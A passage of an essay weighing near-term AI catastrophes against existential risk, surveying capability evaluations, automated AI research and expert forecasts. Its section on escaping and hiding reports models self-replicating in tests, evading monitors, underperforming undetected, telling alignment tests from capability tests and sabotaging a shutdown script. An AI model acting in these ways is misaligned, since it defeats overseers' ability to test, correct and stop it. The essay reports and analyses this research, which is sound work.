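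A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The professionals whose times METR used as a baseline had also never seen the project before, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew the software well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes them. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical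 arguments. Planning against human opposition would presumably take a lot of judgment, so models are probably further from this capability than their time horizon on software tasks suggests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference by comparing horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies, both at 80 percent success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-work horizons also double every four months, they are about 20 or 21 months behind the extrapolated ones, which would move the date for a working-year horizon from September 2028 to around mid-2030. Naam argues that the difference is growing, which would make the date even later.

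### Escaping and hiding

The UK AI Security Institute tested models on simplified self-replication tasks in controlled settings, and the success rate of the best models rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. As Transformer reports, the institute thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. The institute had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

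Breaking into other people's computers has become less of an obstacle since then, as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face showed. But a large model needs many expensive chips, and running a stolen copy on them for months without their owner noticing would be much harder than running a short program.

The evidence on evading oversight is more worrying. In August 2025, according to METR's *Notes*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all struggled to get around monitors. A year later, GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to. In November 2026, METR researchers reported that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) from tests of their capabilities, often because something in the setting looked fake. The researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. A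 model that can tell them apart could behave well only when it is being checked, so good results on alignment tests have become weaker evidence that a model is aligned.

Models still have little control over the reasoning they write before they act. This gives developers an important advantage, because many monitors read that reasoning and work only if the model can't easily control it. In April 2026, METR found that four models followed instructions about how to reason only 2.9 percent of the time on average. A small amount of training raised this to 8.8 percent, which is still low, but the ability was fairly easy to improve.

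Resistance to shutdown has the weakest evidence. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. The models only had to change a file on a computer they were already using, and the researchers could still have turned the computer off. AISI also easily stopped its runaway hacking agents once it noticed them. No published test shows a model that comes close to withstanding a serious attempt to shut it down.

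### AI that does AI research

There is much more evidence on automated research, partly because AI companies want it to succeed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models rated how much of each piece of work was automated, and people supervised the work Claude led.

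The figure leaves out how important each piece of work was and how much time Claude saved. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Anthropic also has a mixed record with such estimates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of problems such as sample size and question framing.

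METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's interpretation of the data, though METR thought several interpretations were plausible.

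Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for AI research, although Anthropic had rated Mythos 5.1 below that threshold in September.

The main dispute is over what caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, so it may have received the same one-time benefit from reasoning models a year later. Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived on most of the measures it examined, but not on a benchmark that gives models few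 attempts and no outside tools. If nostalgebraist is right, METR's estimate of the speed could be correct without implying that AI is now accelerating its own development.

### A sudden fall in prediction errors

More evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before its developer trains it to do useful work. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI published this measure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

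Loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that AI capabilities are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though OpenAI released them nearly three years apart and the later model was far more capable. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training, which this measure doesn't capture. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve, which also falls over time. OpenAI's sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

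OpenAI may also have been partly catching up. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a steep fall in loss even if AI did none of the research, and the fall would slow once OpenAI had used up the backlog. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching break. METR suggested on December 5 that this might be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis. The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

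### Forecasts of what comes next

On November 10, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

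They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research, gave a median date of February 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

METR's assessment influenced the forecasters more than any other single factor, so their forecast doesn't independently confirm it. Their forecasts have also been unstable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt more confident. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, then gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The most aggressive version of their model had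 put less than a 4 percent chance on a speedup as large as the one METR's report implied. They were right to update on such a surprise, but it also suggests that the model may be wrong again, in either direction.

Other forecasters expect these capabilities somewhat later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In February 2026, before most of this evidence existed, a METR researcher's simple model predicted 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032.

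Two founders of Google DeepMind forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. Shane Legg provisionally estimates a 65% chance of "minimal" AGI, an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). An AI could reach either milestone without being able to take control from humanity, which no typical person can do. Both men lead a company that profits from optimism about AI, but they also know more than most outsiders about what is coming.

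In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work, which fits METR's results on judgment.

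This argument seems stronger for the wider economy than for AI companies. A hospital may take years to reorganize around a new tool, but Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by AI rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. Even at AI companies, research depends on computing power, experiments that take time and decisions about what to try. An AI acting against people wouldn't need them to reorganize their work, but it would benefit from any access to money, computers and infrastructure they had already given it.

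### How wide the gap is now

CNAS never expressed the gap in years, but a survey from shortly before its report gives some idea of expectations then. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The AI Futures Project is a much smaller group with unusually early dates, so the difference between 2047 and 2027 exaggerates how far opinion has moved.

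| Measure | Behind catastrophes | Behind existential risk | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company ratings | Hacking Critical at OpenAI since September 2026 | AI research High at OpenAI, not Critical | One level, with no date attached |
| Controlled tests | Astra models took over a simulated company network in every completed run | 60% on simplified self-replication tasks in 2025 | Too little recent data to date |
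| Task length | Hacking horizons already too long for AISI to measure | A working year by September 2028, or mid-2030 for real work | About two to four years |
| Real events | AI-run espionage since September 2025 | Agents escaped tests in July 2026, but people stopped them | Still open |
| Forecasts | Already here for hacking | Superhuman AI researcher from 2027 to about 2032 | About one to six years |

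AI systems already have much of the ability needed for hacking and for helping with known biological weapons, but nobody has shown an AI that can survive and pursue its own plans against determined opposition. Where the measures allow a date, the gap between these capabilities is now probably a few years. It could be longer than the table suggests, because a superhuman AI researcher, or people, would still have to develop the other capabilities. The gap is wider for accidents in finance or nuclear command, because systems that could cause those existed before 2024.

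Models still struggle to choose what to try next in both biology and AI research. If developers fix that weakness in general-purpose models, AI could become able to help people develop new pandemic weapons at about the same time as it becomes able to automate AI research.

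## What forecasters expect

Nobody has good data on most of the factors that determine how likely an AI catastrophe is, so researchers often ask many informed people for probabilities and combine the answers. These forecasts are the most direct evidence of likelihood, rather than capability, but they are harder to check than any test of a model.

### How the panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its three groups in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The 339 experts in the first surveys were computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, including some from CNAS. The 60 superforecasters have exceptional records of accuracy. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent for a year in a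 forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and weights their answers to match the US population.

Panelists answer five or six questions a month. They get background data and exact rules for what counts as a yes, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. Its scoring rules are designed so that forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they really believe. One such rule, the Brier score, sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 percent forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The institute mostly reports medians, which a few extreme answers can't move much.

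The people who agree to join may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who answered the first survey, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Staff of leading AI companies were underrepresented, making up 8 percent of respondents but 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that their main results hardly changed, though reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

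*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists framing and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The wording of a question affects the answers (framing), and people stay too close to a number they have already seen (anchoring). Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show who changes their mind when new evidence arrives, but it doesn't fix a badly worded question.

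The institute first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. It corrected the report after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, pointed out that it had actually asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best. A forecaster could be sure that 23 percent would say so and still think rapid progress very unlikely.

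### Two events of very different size

The panel's most relevant survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results for two kinds of event, neither of which matches the CNAS definition of a catastrophe.

The smaller event is an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by the end of 2050 at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the median member of the public at 35 percent. A single airliner crash could meet this threshold, and local or regional authorities could handle it, so many such events would fall well short of a catastrophe as CNAS defines it.

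The larger event is an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. That is over 800 million people, well short of extinction but far more than the CNAS definition of a catastrophe requires. The institute asked experts how likely this is if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and if it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median forecasts, including those made without either assumption, which the institute reported in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

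| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the forecasts, rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold by 2050 and by 2100, the figure the institute gives, but more than twelvefold by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is mainly because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

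The figures that don't assume a particular pace of progress are closer to the slow row than to the rapid one, which suggests that most experts did not expect rapid progress in early June. Since then, AI agents have attacked outsiders during tests, OpenAI has rated a model Critical for hacking, and METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. The bottom row is more relevant to readers who now expect rapid progress because of this evidence.

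Forecasters also said when they expected the smaller event, assuming it happens at all. They gave one chance in four that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough probability that it happens by 2031:

0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or roughly 15 percent

That is about 15 times the 1 percent they gave the larger event by 2030 assuming rapid progress, and about 50 times the 0.3 percent they gave it without that assumption. The second comparison is fairer because the 62 percent doesn't assume rapid progress either. The dates also differ by a year.

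Multiplying medians is only approximate because the forecaster with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three forecasters give the event a 90, 60 and 20 percent chance of ever happening, and a 10, 25 and 50 percent chance of coming early if it does. Multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives a 9, 15 and 10 percent chance of an early event, so the median is 10 percent. Multiplying the two medians (60 and 25 percent) gives 15 percent. The shortcut works better if forecasters who think the event is likely also expect it soon, which seems plausible here.

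The ratio of 50 is surprisingly small, given that the larger event has to kill about 16 million times as many people. Forecasters may believe that AI accidents have an unusually long tail, in which very large disasters aren't much rarer than small ones. Many of them may also have written down a small number without a clear sense of how 0.3 percent differs from 0.03 percent.

### The causes they rank highest

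For the smaller event, forecasters most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

This ranking fits parts of the CNAS argument better than it fits the companies' capability thresholds, which barely cover infrastructure errors and military systems, two of the top three causes. The ranking should not be applied to the larger event, because a faulty power grid could easily kill 50 people but would be very unlikely to kill 800 million, whereas a pandemic might.

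The panel also forecast losses from ordinary cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, with a 25% chance of $93 billion or more. Many panelists expect deception through faked video and personalized messages to drive the increase. Even $93 billion in losses would be spread across many frauds, so the harm could be enormous without any single event that a government would treat as a catastrophe.

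### Why another survey gave much higher numbers

A survey of 272 international experts seems to contradict the panel. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that these experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which is about 70 times the panel's 0.3 percent.

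Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. This survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A loss of $100 billion would also meet the threshold for the panel's smaller event, so the panel's rough 15 percent is a better comparison for the 21.5 percent.

The method may also have raised the numbers. The experts judged each risk separately in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, get feedback on the group's answers and then revise their own. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome in five years would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9^18). Few experts would probably accept that figure if asked about it directly. The risks overlap a lot, since weapons and hacking appear under more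 than one heading, so the total implied by the answers is lower, but people may still give a risk too much weight when they consider it by itself.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary, reports that five risks stayed above 10 percent even if developers and governments took pragmatic steps to reduce them. One was weapons and cyberattacks, but another was inequality and unemployment, which could be very harmful without overwhelming a state's emergency response.

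### Predicting a laboratory trial

Forecasts about catastrophes are seldom tested, but the Active Site trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in a laboratory, made it possible to test forecasts about one of the steps toward a catastrophe. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the institute asked 77 people for predictions before the results were known. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

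| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, though the order seemed fairly robust.

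The virologists' forecasts of AI's effect were less inaccurate than the superforecasters'. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists' larger mistake was overestimating how well novices would do in a laboratory without AI. If anything, they underestimated how hard the work would be, contrary to Jia and colleagues' argument that biosecurity experts exaggerate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

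The institute also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Such an outbreak would be much closer to a catastrophe, as CNAS defines the term, than either event in the 2026 survey. The question covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, whether or not AI is involved.

The median forecast was 0.3 percent. Among the 65 people who returned for a second survey, the median fell to 0.2 percent after they learned the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. A small change was reasonable after one small trial of models that will be long outdated by 2028.

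Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

A fivefold uplift would not multiply the risk by five if only part of the risk depended on the skills the trial measured. If 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3 came from people who depend on those skills, and the other 0.2 came from laboratory accidents and groups that already have them, the risk would rise to 0.7 percent (5 × 0.1 + 0.2). With the same split, the risk would be 1.2 percent if novices became ten times as successful, close to the 1.3 percent that forecasters gave when asked to imagine a success rate of 50 percent. The forecasters weren't asked to divide the risk this way, but their answers look as if they thought novices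 accounted for about a third of the original risk.

The forecasters did not expect uplift on that scale soon. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. In a group the size of Active Site's, 7 percent is about five people. These predictions may be too low, because people can anchor on a surprising result and because newer models give better advice.

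### When forecasters underestimated AI

Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI models' own capabilities would improve. Most of the 68 experts and top forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

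The same experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and said it would rise to 1.5 percent if AI passed this milestone. Months after AI had passed it, the institute surveyed forecasters for the Active Site study, and their median estimate was still 0.3 percent. The two groups were not identical, and the later one may have decided that a high score on a written test mattered less than it had seemed. Either way, people's predictions of how an event would change their minds are a poor guide to what they will believe afterward.

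Similar misses are common. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that the best model's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed, as the institute acknowledged in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

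In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and experts underestimated it somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

People who expect fast AI progress forecast benchmark results better, but not always progress in hacking or biology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for several AI research benchmarks were close. On a hacking benchmark, they predicted a top score of 62 percent, and the best model scored 82 percent. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its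 risk rating for biological and similar weapons to High in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it.

Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate of how much AI helps people with little training. But OpenAI's rating was partly a precaution, and the Active Site trial found no clear uplift that same summer. The forecasters' error about OpenAI's decision therefore doesn't show that they were wrong about what novices could do.

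Superforecasters did best on the laboratory trial and worst on AI benchmarks, possibly because people with good records in geopolitics have learned that dramatic change is rare and tend to predict less of it. This habit made their forecasts more accurate for the trial, where AI made little difference to novices, but less accurate for the benchmarks, where models improved quickly. Their success with the trial is therefore weak evidence that they understand biological risk better than biologists do.

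### Rare harms with no track record

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how soon models would gain an ability, and in the one careful test available they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different factors in a threat model. If both patterns continue, dangerous capabilities in biology will arrive earlier than forecasters expect but add less risk at first. This is less reassuring for hacking, because agents can work alone.

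Forecasts of the catastrophes themselves are much harder to check. If forecasters were well calibrated, about three in every 1,000 events they gave a 0.3 percent chance would happen. Testing this would take thousands of similar questions, and no one has nearly that many about AI catastrophes.

Prizes for accuracy don't help much either. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.1 percent gets 0.000001. Their estimates differ tenfold, but their scores differ by only about 0.0001. Most panelists also won't live long enough to win a prize for a forecast about 2100.

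In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between how well people predicted near-term events and how large they thought the long-term risks were, so accuracy on easier questions can't show whom to believe. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would predict well in every year before a catastrophe and then miss the catastrophe itself.

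The medians also hide wide disagreement. In the first survey about the Active Site trial, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.005, 0.05, 0.3, 1 and 10 percent. Their median is 0.3 percent, but their average is about 2.3 percent, because the median doesn't depend on how high the highest forecast is. Medians have a good record on ordinary questions, but for a rare disaster it isn't clear whether the person who says 10 percent is wrong or has noticed something the others missed. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention might reasonably give some weight to the second possibility.

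Some catastrophes may be missing from the forecasts. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has imagined, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past ones. They propose having one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. US law already requires insurers to estimate losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks of kinds that have never occurred. Underwriters would still lack data on how often AI catastrophes happen, as Carpenter and colleagues partly concede, but a detailed scenario is easier to criticize than a bare percentage.

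Forecasters' comparisons may be more trustworthy than their percentages, because someone who overestimates or underestimates every risk can still judge correctly which of two situations is worse. In the 2025 biology study, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4 percent if AI companies also had strong safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Even if both estimates are several times too high, the experts clearly thought these measures would remove most of the added risk.

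AI may soon make forecasts like these much cheaper. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the probability of catastrophic events. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well AI does on other kinds, such as conditional questions about how the risk of a catastrophe would change with rapid AI progress or stronger safeguards.

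## Does being nearer make a risk more pressing?

Forecasters expect smaller AI disasters to be more likely than enormous ones and to come sooner. But governments should not necessarily deal with the smaller ones first, because a later disaster can be more important and may be preventable only if people start work on it early.

### The argument in steps

The CNAS argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

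1. Catastrophic risks are less speculative than existential risks.
2. The capabilities that could enable catastrophes are closer to development.
3. Many catastrophic risks are variants of threats that the US government already treats as priorities.
4. Catastrophic risks therefore deserve attention first.

Drexel and Withers are more cautious. They call catastrophic risks "of nearer-term relevance", especially to national security professionals, but warn those professionals not to "over-fixate on worst-case scenarios" at the expense of developing a powerful technology.

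"First" here can mean that officials should work on catastrophic risks now and existential ones later, or that catastrophic risks matter more and should get the money whenever there isn't enough for both. The premises give some support to working on catastrophic risks now, but they don't establish that those risks matter more, because they include no comparison of how bad the outcomes would be.

The same premises would also put today's harms ahead of catastrophes. Discrimination by AI systems isn't speculative, requires no new capability and often breaks laws that governments already enforce. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues similarly that people can see AI doing damage now, without waiting for a future catastrophe. CNAS has to appeal to the size of a catastrophe to explain why it deserves more attention than these harms. But extinction is larger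 still, so it would rank higher unless it is extremely improbable or nobody can do anything about it.

### Comparing expected losses

A common way to weigh size against likelihood is to multiply them. A 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people gives 100,000 expected deaths (0.1 × 1,000,000). Extinction would kill all eight billion people now alive, so a 0.00125 percent chance of it (100,000 ÷ 8 billion), or one in 80,000, gives the same number. This calculation leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

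Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a slightly more detailed formula, multiplying the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He accepts that extinction involves an enormous exposure, but objects that the far likelier losses are "much more mundane". He is probably right, but those losses would have to be likelier by a very large factor to pose as great a risk. In the example above, the catastrophe must be 8,000 times as likely as extinction to match it.

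*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10 percent. Even if that estimate is 1,000 times too high, a 0.01 percent chance means 800,000 expected deaths, eight times as many as the catastrophe. Someone who considers extinction practically impossible will reject even that figure, but that disagreement is about probability and has little to do with which risk is nearer.

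A delay of a few years makes little difference to how much a risk matters, even with the discount economists usually apply to later benefits. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, preventing a death five years from now counts for about 86 percent as much as preventing one today, and at 7 percent it counts for about 71 percent. If the extinction risk came five years after the catastrophe, it would need a probability of 0.0014 percent at the lower rate or 0.0018 percent at the higher one to matter as much as the catastrophe, instead of 0.00125 percent.

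Nearness matters somewhat more because a risk that starts earlier could cause harm in more years. If the million-death catastrophe had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, four extra years would add about 40,000 expected deaths. A 0.0005 percent chance of extinction would account for the same number of expected deaths.

### Reasons to start with catastrophes anyway

A government deciding what to fund needs to know how much its money would reduce expected losses, not just how large they are. Suppose a billion dollars would lower the chance of the million-death catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent, preventing 10,000 expected deaths. To prevent as many by reducing the risk of extinction, the same money would have to lower that risk by 0.000125 percentage points, or about one in 800,000.

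Nobody knows how to tell whether a project has hit that target, even though it looks easy. A project might do nothing, or make things worse by helping to build more capable systems. The evidence about nearer risks is better. A software company can check whether an update has fixed a flaw, and researchers can test whether filters block dangerous biology requests. Forecasters also expected safeguards and DNA screening to remove most of the epidemic risk that AI might add. Researchers can't run a comparable test of methods for controlling an AI far more capable than people, because no such AI exists.

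Some critics go further and say that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. That argument was more convincing before AI agents broke out of their test environments and models learned to tell when developers were checking their behavior. Researchers can study both problems now, though what they learn may not apply to much more capable systems.

Another reason to begin with the nearer risk is that there is more time to deal with the more distant one. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wants humanity to do much more about existential risk, writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that will strike soon. Later generations can deal with later risks, and they will probably have more resources and will see more clearly what needs to be done.

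Whether a nearer risk is more pressing depends on how long the defenses against each risk take to prepare. Suppose defenses against a biological attack take one year and must be ready by 2028, while defenses against loss of control take six years and must be ready by 2032. Work on the biological defenses can wait until 2027, but work on loss of control has to start in 2026, so the later danger deserves attention first even if timing is the only consideration.

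Acting later also requires a warning. Ord gives extra priority to risks that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller disasters, and he thinks AI may be one of them. Irving (2026) is titled *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. The accidents of July 2026 were warnings of a sort, so Ord may have been too pessimistic, but a warning helps only if people have enough time left to respond.

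### The case for putting existential risk first

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an early version of this case at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, he argued, so the few thousand years of civilization so far could be a tiny part of human history.

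Nick Bostrom put numbers on this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, the future would contain 10^16 lives:

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

Lowering the risk of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save a hundred million (10^8) lives in expectation. On this view, even a very small reduction in existential risk is worth more than preventing almost any catastrophe from which humanity would recover.

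Bostrom and Ord define existential risk to include extinction, collapse and any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as a world dictatorship that never ends. Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and the risk from AI that doesn't share human values at about one in ten. He also gave reasons to care about existential risk that don't depend on counting future lives. The victims of extinction would include everyone alive today, and humanity can't learn to avoid existential catastrophes by trial and error.

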